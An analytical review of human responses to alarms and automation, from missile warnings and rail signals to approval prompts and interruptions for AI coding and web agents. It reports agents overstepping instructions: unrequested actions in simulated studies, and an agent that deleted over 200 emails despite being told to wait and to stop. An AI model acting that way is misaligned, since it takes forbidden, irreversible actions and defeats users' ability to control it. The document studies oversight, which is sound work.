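### Evacuation alerts by phone

*Behavioral response to mobile phone evacuation alerts* (2025) used mobile network data to examine how people responded to evacuation warnings during the February 2024 wildfires around Valparaíso, Chile. According to an abstract on The Living Library, the number of phones connected in warned areas fell by 80% within an hour and a half of the first alert, and later messages had less effect.

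The weaker effect of later messages has a simpler explanation than the similar fading response in Ukraine. If most people leave after the first message, few remain to respond to the second, and those who do may be unable to leave or determined to stay. The 80% drop may overstate the response to the alerts, since a fire can cut the power to phone masts, and some people would have left because they saw flames or smoke. Many people left areas that had received no warning. The study therefore shows that people in danger moved quickly, but not how much of that movement the alerts caused.

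### Comparing the settings

Knowing how often alarms are true does not by itself tell us how people will respond to them.

| Setting | Share of alarms that are true | Training | What a response involves | Time available | Typical response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance instruction | Unknown | Simulator practice and a binding rule | A brief change of height | Seconds | 55% followed and 31% followed weakly after eight seconds |
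| Controllers' conflict alert | 53% in the US study, under 1% in West Africa | Extensive | An instruction to a pilot | Usually a minute or two | No clear loss of response to true alerts in the US |
| Bedside monitor | Under 1% actionable in the larger video study | Professional | Leaving other work or another patient | Seconds to many minutes | About ten minutes, but one minute for life-threatening rhythms |
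| Prescribing alert | Varies widely | Professional | Changing or cancelling an order | No fixed deadline | About 73% overridden at one hospital |
| Air-raid alert | Unknown | Little | Up to an hour or more in shelter | Minutes | Strong at first, then weaker |

US controllers and nurses both seem to have focused on the alarms that mattered, although the nurses' alarms were far less likely to be true. Both had other information, such as a radar screen or knowledge of the patient. Ukrainian civilians had little to help them decide which alerts to take seriously, apart from the special warnings and their distance from the front. This difference fits the laboratory finding that people are less likely to ignore alarms altogether when they can check them.

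Training and strict rules do not guarantee compliance. Pilots have the clearest orders of any group in the table and lose little by obeying, yet they often respond to collision-avoidance instructions too weakly or not at all. They may never have received a real one before, they have only seconds to respond, and they often believe their own evidence is better than the machine's. Conditions are almost the opposite for doctors, who see prescribing alerts routinely and can take their time, yet they also override many of them.

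A shortage of time therefore cannot explain overrides in general. The settings differ in too many ways for us to tell how much each factor matters. Researchers also measured different kinds of noncompliance, such as a pilot climbing too slowly, a nurse arriving after ten minutes and a doctor clicking "override".

### Why records cannot prove a cry-wolf effect

To show a cry-wolf effect, researchers need evidence that false alarms caused people to respond more slowly or less often, but records show only that the two occurred together. For example, a hospital nurse might meet 10 false alarms in a quiet two-hour period and 60 in a busy one, and take four minutes to respond in the quiet period and nine in the busy one. False alarms would appear to slow the nurse down, but the extra five minutes could come entirely from having more patients to look after. This problem is likely to be common because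 sicker patients both set off more alarms and need more care.

Non-actionable alarms were associated with slower responses in Bonafide's first study but not in the second, which adjusted for more of the nurses' circumstances. That adjustment may not fully explain the difference, because the first study measured exposure by counting the patient's alarms and the second by counting the nurse's.

Differences between facilities can also hide a real cry-wolf effect. Facilities with many false alerts may have more experienced controllers, or managers who remind staff to take every alert seriously. If so, their controllers might respond as well as those elsewhere, even though false alerts slowed each of them down.

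Changes in how people responded over time are also hard to interpret. Between March and September 2022, Ukrainians experienced many false alerts, but they also moved house, returned to work, learned where attacks were likely and became used to the war. Any of these could have weakened their response. Comparing areas with more and fewer false alerts helps, but those areas also differed in other ways.

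Even if the effect were proven, people would not necessarily be making a mistake, since ignoring an unreliable alarm can be the better choice. Records rarely show how harmful each outcome would be, so researchers usually cannot tell from them whether people adjusted sensibly or became dangerously complacent.

Hospitals could run a much better test by choosing wards at random and changing the alarm limits there to remove some of the non-actionable alarms, while leaving staffing and the most serious alarms as they were. If nurses on those wards then responded faster to the serious alarms than nurses elsewhere, the non-actionable alarms had probably been slowing them down. Researchers would still need to check that the nurses were not faster simply because they had fewer alarms to answer.

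## Studies of people approving and stopping AI agents

An AI agent that can run commands, send messages or spend money can do harm within seconds, and the usual safeguard is to make it wait for a person's approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks for approval by default before running commands or changing files.

### Why a prompt is not an alarm

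An alarm gives people information just by sounding. In the earlier example, the alarm raised the estimated chance of danger from 1% to 16%. A prompt that appears before every command leaves the estimate at 1%, because it appears whether or not anything is wrong. The only warning is in the wording of the command, so a user who doesn't read the command gets no warning.

Reading a prompt is not always worth the effort. Suppose that reading one is a tenth as bad as a needless refusal, and that a dangerous command is 20 times as bad. A user who would otherwise approve everything should then read the prompts only if more than one command in 200 is dangerous. If a dangerous command is 1,000 times as bad as a needless refusal, the threshold falls to one in 10,000. Someone experimenting on a spare copy of a program can therefore reasonably click through prompts that someone working on a company's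 live database ought to read.

The agent waits for an answer, so it does not act if the user freezes or leaves the room. Freezing therefore cannot explain a high approval rate.

Users approved 97% of prompts in the Anthropic figures mentioned earlier, although the company's article on building auto mode put the share at 93%. When the agent presents a plan instead of a single command, users reject it 39% of the time. Anthropic takes this contrast as a sign that people look harder at plans than at commands.

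The contrast shows that users don't approve everything out of habit. But they can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different approach. And by the time a command appears, they may already have agreed to the plan behind it, so a careful user could well reject a third of plans and hardly any commands.

Many users also avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. The 97% figure covers only the prompts that still appeared.

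### One dangerous command in a long session

In the test described earlier, Anthropic planted one clearly dangerous command in each tester's session. Of the 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it and the rest approved it. Auto mode, a feature in which an AI classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
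|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode stopped alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but 5% of those it allowed, so the commands it allowed were apparently harder for people to recognise too. A person who reviews only what a classifier has allowed may therefore catch an even smaller share than the overall 13.6%.

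Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, in which people respond less and less to something that keeps recurring. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who saw the command late may have been the ones who clicked through prompts fastest. They may also have been more tired.

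A tester who has seen only harmless prompts also has good reason to expect another. If the tester started with no idea how common dangerous prompts were, Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance that the next one is dangerous as 1/(n + 2) after n harmless prompts, which is about 14% after five and 2% after 50. People might therefore sensibly read less closely as a session goes on. This could explain why they failed to read the dangerous command, but not why anyone who did read it would approve it.

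The results don't include how often testers refused safe commands. If they refused 3%, as users do with prompts in ordinary work, their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.8, which is poor. If they refused safe and dangerous commands equally often, their sensitivity was zero.

The same gap makes the decline during the session hard to interpret. Refusing 17% of dangerous commands and 3% of safe ones gives a d′ of 0.9. If testers were still refusing 3% of safe commands after 50 prompts, their d′ had fallen to 0.2 and they could barely tell the two apart. If they were refusing only 0.5% of safe commands, their d′ had not changed and they had become more willing to approve any command.

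The setting may have made testers careless. They worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, and may have assumed that nothing they approved could do damage. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. It is hard to say which influence was stronger.

Anthropic published the results in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default for most subscribers, so it had a commercial reason to show that people are poor reviewers. The counts could still be accurate, but the comparison with auto mode depends on which commands the company chose. Auto mode did less well on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and an earlier version missed 17% of them. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully. The test measured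 typical testers, and most of them evidently did not review that carefully.

The company also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. However, a safety system had already flagged all of these sessions for review, and an AI model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so if they preferred manual approval for riskier work, that alone could explain the difference.

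### Supervising an agent through a simulated day

Yan's preprint of August 2026 fills one of the gaps in Anthropic's test, because it reports how people treated both wanted and unwanted actions. In the simulated day described earlier, 7 of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, used one of three permission designs:

- With per-action approval, participants decided on all 18 actions.
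- With automated review, an AI model let 8 actions run and sent the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 unrequested ones.
- With standing rules, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
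|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who had to approve each action individually blocked about 60% of the unrequested actions but only 6% of the required ones. This corresponds to a d′ of about 1.8, where 0 would mean they blocked both kinds at the same rate.

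Anthropic's testers caught a much smaller share of the dangerous commands, and several differences between the studies could explain this. In Yan's study, 39% of the actions were unrequested, whereas each Anthropic tester saw only one dangerous command in a session. Yan also described actions, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, in plain language. Yan's participants only had to supervise the agent, while Anthropic's testers were trying to get coding work done. Comparing the studies cannot show which difference mattered most.

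Automated review made the prompts more like alarms. Seven of the ten actions it sent to participants were unrequested, and participants knew that the assistant would ask when it was unsure. They still blocked slightly fewer unrequested actions than people who received a prompt for every action, though the difference could be due to chance. However, "unsure" is only a vague warning, and nobody told participants how often the assistant's warnings were correct.

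Participants who set standing rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions. Their rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of participants who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). It was also about 15 points lower than the automated review group's rate, but that difference was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

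Few actions went ahead under the rules alone. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, 133 did so because the participant approved them when asked. The table shows how often people approved each action when prompted.

| Unrequested action | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
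|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Approvals did not closely follow how serious an action was. In the per-action group, 12 of the 34 participants approved the insurance, and the same number approved permanently deleting a document and reading private messages. The phone call, discussed earlier, was the clear exception. Excluding it, this group blocked 68% of the unrequested actions.

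It is not clear why people with standing rules approved so much. Participants who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, so the prompts in that category went to people who were more willing to consider those actions. This difference could inflate the percentages in the last column, but it cannot explain why the group blocked less overall, because that total includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Some participants may have felt they had already dealt with the risks by setting rules, but Yan's data cannot confirm this.

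Participants in the rule group also approved 24 of 56 prompts for unrequested actions of a kind they had said beforehand the assistant should never take. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, including the one that protected them least.

The study simulated a day in a session of about 11 minutes, with nobody's own money or messages at risk. Yan, the only author, had no access to an ethics board, so the study had no formal ethics review. Yan later recruited extra participants for the rule group alone, so these participants were not randomly assigned. Among the people recruited before then, the rule group still blocked 25 points less than the per-action group, but only 16 of those people had used rules. In the study's favour, Yan registered the main outcomes and the criteria for excluding participants before collecting the data.

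### Interrupting an agent at work

Users who switch off approval prompts can still watch the agent and interrupt it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude Code records to examine how approval and interruption change with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, which rose to more than 40% by about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

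Anthropic infers that people stop approving each action and start monitoring the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's press report *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the figures, because the intervention rate nearly doubled but experienced users still left the agent alone in nine turns out of ten.

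The increase in interruptions may come from users switching off the prompts rather than becoming more vigilant. A new user who dislikes a command can refuse it at the prompt, which is not an interruption. An experienced user who has switched the prompts off has to interrupt the agent to stop the same command. Interruptions could therefore become more common even if people stopped the agent no more often than before.

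Longer turns could have a similar effect, because they give people more time to interrupt. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Interrupting 5% of 45-second turns means one interruption per 15 minutes of the agent's work, and so does interrupting 9% of 81-second turns. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. People who found the agent unhelpful may also have given up early, so those who reached hundreds of sessions may be a different kind of user.

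Most interruptions seem to have little to do with danger. Anthropic had its AI model Claude sort 500,000 of them by cause. In 32% of cases, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user had already received enough help to carry on alone. Some corrections may have prevented harm, but Anthropic's list of common reasons does not include preventing harm as a separate category. The interruption rate is therefore a poor guide to how well people would stop a dangerous action.

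People may also step in less as agents improve. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. On complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. These pauses help only when the agent recognises that it is unsure.

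### When people take over from a web agent

Usage records show when people press stop, but little about what they do next. Huq and colleagues captured more of this by recording 20 people using a web-browsing agent. On the ten tasks that everyone did, people took an average of 1.6 of the 8.7 steps themselves, and on tasks they had chosen, they took 0.9 of 7. These averages are uncertain, because the study's reported total of human steps would imply nearly four per task.

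People corrected mistakes such as acting too early, for example by choosing a location filter before finishing a product search, and repeating the same useless action. Some people discovered their preferences only by watching the agent. Someone who had asked it to buy toothpaste might not think to mention a brand until it picked the wrong one.

Some users stopped the agent before it had made any mistake, especially if they feared a mistake they could not undo. They tended to do this on tasks they had already had to repeat because of errors. Stopping early is closer to deciding in advance when to halt a machine than to reacting to a warning, and it leaves more time to act.

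Huq and colleagues sorted users into four groups by how they shared control with the agent. One group never intervened. A second stepped in rarely and late, then usually finished the task themselves. A third took over often and alternated with the agent, and the fourth made short, early corrections and handed control back. The sorting method always produces as many groups as the researchers request, and 20 people are too few to show that these are four natural types. But the differences matter for safety, because an agent that relies on its user to stop it would have gone unchecked with the people who never intervened.

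The timing of interventions was hard to predict. The researchers excluded people who never intervened, then trained AI models on the remaining recorded sessions to predict at each step whether the user would take over. The best model was right 85.3% of the time. A rule that always predicted no intervention scored the same, because people intervened at only about one step in seven. The model did identify some interventions, but the screen and the task history evidently left out much of what made people act.

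### Lapses that people do not notice

People who fail to stop an agent may believe that they are supervising it well. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it had a fault that made an automatic check fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a hidden fault that the check missed.

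A failed check was equivalent to an alarm, and a passed check to silence. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions, so participants had reason not to rely on a pass. They still left 43 of the 71 hidden faults unresolved. After 34 of those failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required check, but their extra steps were often too general to help. In one task, the agent wrote a program that added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to check its own work, would probably not have revealed the fault, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero.

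Dissanayake and colleagues traced where participants' checks failed. Participants examined a risk relevant to the task in 40 cases, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that exposed the fault. They recognised the fault in 30 of those 35 cases and fixed it in 26. Two more participants resolved a fault by other means. Skitka had concluded from the flight simulations that people obey false prompts mainly because they don't check. In this study most people did check, but they often checked the wrong thing, and in five cases they produced evidence of the fault without recognising it.

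Pausing seems to have helped. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on those in which they didn't. They also spent a larger share of that time without typing, about 62% compared with 43%. Some of the extra time went on repairing the fault, so the figures do not show that slowing down would have helped in the failed tasks. Heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish successes from failures. Participants were more likely reading and thinking during the pauses than reacting to stress, although nothing in the experiment was threatening.

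A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a task with a failed check, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive because only six people contributed to the second figure and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty.

Feedback had a clearer effect. After participants learned their results on the first three tasks, their success with hidden faults rose from 28% to 51% in the next three. Practice and suspicion may each explain some of this increase. One participant said the poor results made them suspect a trap. Outside an experiment, people may not learn about the faults they missed until much later, if at all.

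Programming skill also seemed to matter more than experience with agents. Beginners resolved 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. However, there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often gave tasks to AI agents did no better than those who rarely did.

### Habituation and time pressure

None of these studies reports giving people a deadline for each decision. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per prompt on average when they approved every action, and nothing prevented them from taking longer. The low refusal rates in Anthropic's test and the missed faults in the coding experiment therefore show that people can supervise poorly even when they could have taken longer, but they do not show what happens when people run out of time.

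Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI before their experiment, and some said they checked less when they were busy or wanted to finish. One said that at such times they might not notice they had stopped paying attention. These are recollections from a few people, but they suggest that wanting to get work done can create time pressure even without a countdown on the screen.

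Habituation and time pressure call for different remedies. If people stop reading because nearly every prompt is harmless, showing fewer prompts might help, but giving them another minute will do little. If they read carefully but run out of time, they need earlier warnings or an agent that waits. The two problems can be hard to tell apart, as with the nurses who responded more slowly later in their shifts.

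An experiment could separate habituation from time pressure by varying both the number of harmless prompts before a dangerous one and the time allowed to answer. Habituation should reduce refusals after many prompts even with unlimited time, while time pressure should change responses even at the first prompt. Researchers would need to place the dangerous prompt at random, record refusals of safe actions, and count expired prompts separately from deliberate refusals.

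When an agent does not wait for approval, its speed determines how long a person has to stop it. In the study by Huq and colleagues, the web agent took about 13 seconds per step on the standard tasks, so a person had roughly that long to notice a problem with a step and prevent it. The study did not measure how quickly people reacted or how often they tried to intervene but were too late. Intervening in time also helps only if the agent stops when told to, and one agent kept deleting its user's email after she told it to stop.

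Yan suggests applying this kind of deadline to everyday permissions. Actions that users can reverse would go ahead after a short countdown unless the user cancelled them. This would spare people many clicks, but the action would also go ahead if someone froze, looked away or read slowly. A five-second countdown would end before Yan's participants usually made up their minds.

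## Case reports of alarms believed, doubted and overridden

An inquiry into a single alarm can reconstruct what the operator saw and knew, and when each event happened. Most experiments and radar records show only a click or a change of course. In the five cases below, people doubted a missile warning, believed a false one, waited for a train to stop, fought an aircraft's automatic trim and tried to halt an AI agent.

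### A Soviet missile warning, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in an early-warning bunker south of Moscow and a display showed the word "LAUNCH". A satellite had apparently detected a missile leaving the United States, and the count soon rose to five. The commanding officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported that the system was giving false information. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001) suggest in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* that high clouds over a Montana missile base had reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors, where it resembled the glow of rocket exhaust.

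Petrov gave three main reasons for doubting the alarm. He expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, which Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives as his main reason. He distrusted the satellite system, which was new. He knew it unusually well, since Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* reports that he spent most of his time fine-tuning its software. The ground radars had also not confirmed a launch.

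The third reason, that the radars had detected nothing, was weak. The satellites could give about 30 minutes' warning of an attack and the radars about 15, so the radars would have shown nothing for roughly the first 15 minutes of a real attack. Petrov reportedly decided in less than five minutes, too early for the lack of radar detections to be evidence either way. It would have become good evidence later.

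Petrov also had less authority than the story of the man who saved the world suggests. He could not launch anything. His centre checked satellite warnings before forwarding them to the main early-warning command centre, and the alert may have reached the General Staff automatically. Forden and colleagues write that it is unclear who could have ordered a launch at the time. *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), an Associated Press interview with Petrov published in the Los Angeles Times, cites the retired general Vladimir Dvorkin as saying that Soviet leaders would have waited for radar confirmation before retaliating.

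Petrov's accounts differ in ways that affect what the case shows about hesitation. He told the Washington Post that he had a "funny feeling" in his gut, made a decision, "and that was it". In the 2015 interview he said he had been only 50/50 sure. He also said he had no time to think about whether he would start a world war, which was the motive a film about him had given him.

He also described his physical reaction in several ways. He told the Post that he and his team were in shock for 15 seconds. In the Sun Journal, he recalled weak legs and a stupor before his sense of duty took over. An article held by the National Security Archive quotes him telling the BBC in 2013 that he only had to reach for the phone but could not move.

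If he never moved, fear, more than judgement, might have kept him from passing on the warning. But in the 2015 interview he said he reported to his commander that the alarm was false. The two accounts could both be true if he froze briefly and then made the call. A fifteen-second freeze would have used up little of the time he had, whereas the entire New York flight lasted less than fifteen seconds.

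### Patriot missile batteries, 2003

Patriot is a US air-defence system whose computer tracks objects in the sky and classifies them as threats or friendly aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews twice acted on wrong classifications and shot down aircraft from their own side.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both of its crew. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide. They sent an electronic request for identification, to which friendly aircraft reply automatically, and fired in self-defence after receiving no answer.

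The crew had therefore checked the alarm, and the result seemed to confirm it. But a friendly aircraft with broken equipment would have failed to answer just as an enemy missile would, and the investigators thought that the Tornado's equipment had probably lost power. The crew also lacked a full picture of the airspace because some of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. According to the summary, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had delayed firing. That delay might have killed them if the symbol had been correct.

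On 2 April, a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after the system classified it as a ballistic missile, and the pilot died. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in his 2018 book *Army of None* that a commander ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution. The battery then fired because it was in automatic mode, which allowed a launch unless the crew intervened. The commander may have believed that the decision to fire was still to come.

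Such mistakes were likely because coalition flights far outnumbered missile attacks. In a 2005 summary, the US Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine ballistic missile attacks. If the system had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms along with nine true ones. At one in 1,000, it would have produced about 41 false alarms, and only 18% of all alarms would have been true. The board wrote that operators had learned to trust the software, and that the largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks. How much blame the crews deserve is still debatable, since they followed their training and had evidence that seemed to support the computer.

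### The signaller at Ladbroke Grove, 1999

On 5 October 1999, a commuter train leaving Paddington station in London passed a red signal and collided with a high-speed train coming the other way. Thirty-one people died, including both drivers. A signaller in the Slough control room had received an alarm 21 seconds earlier and took 18 seconds to respond.

| Seconds after the first alarm | Event |
|---:|---|
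| 0 | Alarm shows the commuter train on the track beyond the red signal |
| 7 | Second alarm shows it on the next stretch of track |
| 18 | The signaller responds |
| 20 | Third alarm |
| 21 | The trains collide |

Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, criticised the delay, but Stanton and Baber (2008) argue in *Modelling of human alarm handling response times* that it was reasonable, even commendable.

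All alarms at the workstation made the same "tweet", so the signaller had to search a list to find out what had happened. Only about 1% of them required him to do anything. Some were set off by trains shunting or by quirks in the track circuits. Even when a train really had passed a red signal, the driver usually stopped soon afterwards and telephoned. The signaller told the inquiry that this had happened in every incident of this kind he had dealt with. Railway Gazette reports that eight other drivers had passed the same signal since 1993 and had all stopped in time. This driver was accelerating, believing the signal was clear.

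This history explains why the signaller waited, but does not fully justify it. After eight safe stops, Laplace's rule, used earlier for approval prompts, gives a one in ten chance that the next train will not stop. A needless emergency stop would have delayed some passengers, but a collision could kill many, so he should have tried to stop the trains as soon as he understood the alarm. The railway's rule book also required signallers to act immediately, although it did not specify whether to send a stop message, change a signal or switch the points.

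Stanton and Baber built two models to estimate how long a response should take. The first divides handling an alarm into stages. They took the shortest time for each stage from 13 studies, mostly of aviation and process control:

| Stage | Shortest time |
|---|---:|
| Noticing the alarm | 1 second |
| Acknowledging it | 1 second |
| Analysing it | 2 seconds |
| Investigating the cause | 6 seconds |
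| Correcting the problem | 7 seconds |
| Total | 17 seconds |

The longest times add up to 90 seconds. Of the six studies that timed corrective action, only one reported an average below 18 seconds.

The second model covers the signaller's own task. It divides the task into steps such as hearing the tweet, reading the message, finding the train and moving the cursor. The time for each step comes from research on people using computers. Some steps, such as hearing and looking, can overlap, but a person cannot look at two screens at once. The longest chain of sequential steps takes 18.6 seconds, which Stanton and Baber round to 19. If the signaller had sent a stop message before changing the signal, the task would have taken about 24 seconds according to the model.

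Both estimates are close to 18 seconds, but they do not settle whether the signaller should have waited for confirmation. The second model predicts a response after about 19 seconds because it assumes that he sought confirmation by watching the train, reading a second alarm and finding the train again before deciding that it would not stop. Without those extra steps, which take nearly four seconds, it predicts a response after about 15 seconds. Neither model can show what he was thinking, because someone who worked faster than the model predicts but hesitated for a few seconds would also have taken 18 seconds.

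Sources also disagree on whether a faster response would have helped. According to Stanton and Baber, Cullen accepted that an earlier response could not have prevented the crash. Railway Gazette reports that an immediate emergency message to the commuter train might well have prevented it. But nobody could have sent a considered message immediately, because in the first model, responding takes at least 11 seconds even without investigating. That would have left the driver ten seconds to hear the message and brake. The trains were approaching each other at a combined 130 mph, or about 58 metres per second.

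### Automatic trim on the Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2019

In two 737 MAX crashes, pilots had to stop an automatic action as well as interpret alarms. A function called MCAS pushed the nose down by adjusting the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. A faulty sensor set it off on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

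NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing expected 737 MAX pilots to recognise unwanted stabiliser movement easily, take "immediate action" to counter it and, if it continued, follow the runaway stabiliser procedure, which includes switching off the electric trim. The US House transportation committee's 2020 report on the aircraft put the assumed reaction time at four seconds and reported that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator.

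Boeing based its assessment partly on simulator tests that reproduced the stabiliser movement but not the other effects of a faulty sensor. The real crews also had a false stall warning and alerts that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and the Ethiopian crew received a master caution alert as well. Each of these alerts could suggest a different procedure, whereas the simulator pilots had only one problem to recognise.

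| Flight | Response to the automatic trim |
|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the crash | Countered several movements, noticed the pattern and switched off the electric trim; landed safely |
| Lion Air 610 | Countered more than 20 movements, but not the last few fully |
| Ethiopian 302 | Partly countered the first movement, fully countered the second, then switched off the electric trim, which was apparently back on before the crash |

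The accident crews actively responded. On the Ethiopian flight, the first automatic movement lasted nine seconds, and the captain began to trim the nose back up about three seconds after it ended. His response therefore came about 12 seconds after the movement began, three times the assumed four seconds. He may have pulled on the control column sooner, which this figure would not include.

Pilots could temporarily override MCAS with the trim switch, but if the faulty reading continued, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after they released the switch. The crew had to use the cutout switches to stop it. Counting each override as a success would give the Lion Air crew more than 20 successes, even though MCAS remained active after each one.

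The cutout switches stopped MCAS on the Ethiopian flight but left the aircraft trimmed nose-down, so the crew had to keep pulling back on the control column to stay level. The flight recorder shows two brief electric trim movements about 32 seconds before impact, which suggest that someone had switched the trim power back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again. The recorder does not show why the crew would have restored the power.

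The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses. It cited research suggesting that competing alerts can narrow attention and delay action. The board's chairman said in an NTSB announcement that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions, so it does not establish how long the extra alerts delayed each crew. The earlier Lion Air crew recovered despite similar alerts, but one successful crew does not show that recovery was likely.

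### An AI agent that kept deleting email, 2026

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to look through her inbox. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200 emails anyway. She told it to stop in messages from her phone, but the deletions continued, so she ran to the computer it was running on to halt it.

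She had tested the agent on a less important inbox for weeks, and it had behaved well. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, she thought the larger inbox had triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses its record of a conversation to save space. If the condensed version left out her instruction to wait, the agent would have carried on without it. Her test would not have revealed this problem if the smaller inbox never triggered compaction.

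No alarm sounded and no approval prompt appeared, so Yue had to notice the deletions herself. The time from the first deletion to the last would therefore include the time she took to notice, the time she took to respond and the delay caused by a control that did not work. Suppose she noticed after 20 seconds, sent a stop message five seconds later and reached the computer after another 95. The deletions would have lasted two minutes, but she would have responded within five seconds of noticing, and the failed control would account for the last 95 seconds. The published accounts give no such timings, so they do not show whether she hesitated. They do show that she tried to halt the agent before it stopped, and the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) also records repeated remote attempts.

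Her stop messages seemed to give her control but had no effect, which makes them what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. Yan cites the incident as evidence that an instruction in plain language is not an enforced limit. A program outside the agent could have blocked every deletion until she approved it, whatever the agent's record of the conversation contained. A stop button should likewise cut off the agent's access to the inbox instead of sending the agent another message to interpret.

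The cause remains uncertain, because compaction is Yue's own explanation and the news accounts report no independent examination of the agent's logs. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent apologised and promised not to do it again, but a language model can produce an apology without any record of what went wrong.

### What cases can and cannot establish

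Individual cases can reveal causes that are lost in averages. The email incident alone is enough to prove that a person can promptly try to stop an agent and still fail. The Lion Air crews show that people can override a machine many times without halting it. The Patriot crew's minute shows how a check can make a wrong alarm more convincing.

A good timeline can also rule out explanations. At Ladbroke Grove, the workstation's log shows that a second alarm arrived seven seconds after the first, so any account in which the signaller waited for confirmation has to fit that timing. For the 737 MAX, flight recorders show to within seconds when pilots used the trim. The timings for Petrov and Yue come mostly from what they said afterwards. Petrov gave his interviews more than 15 years after the event, and Mosier's pilots misremembered events much sooner than that. He may have overestimated in hindsight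 how much the lack of radar confirmation influenced his decision.

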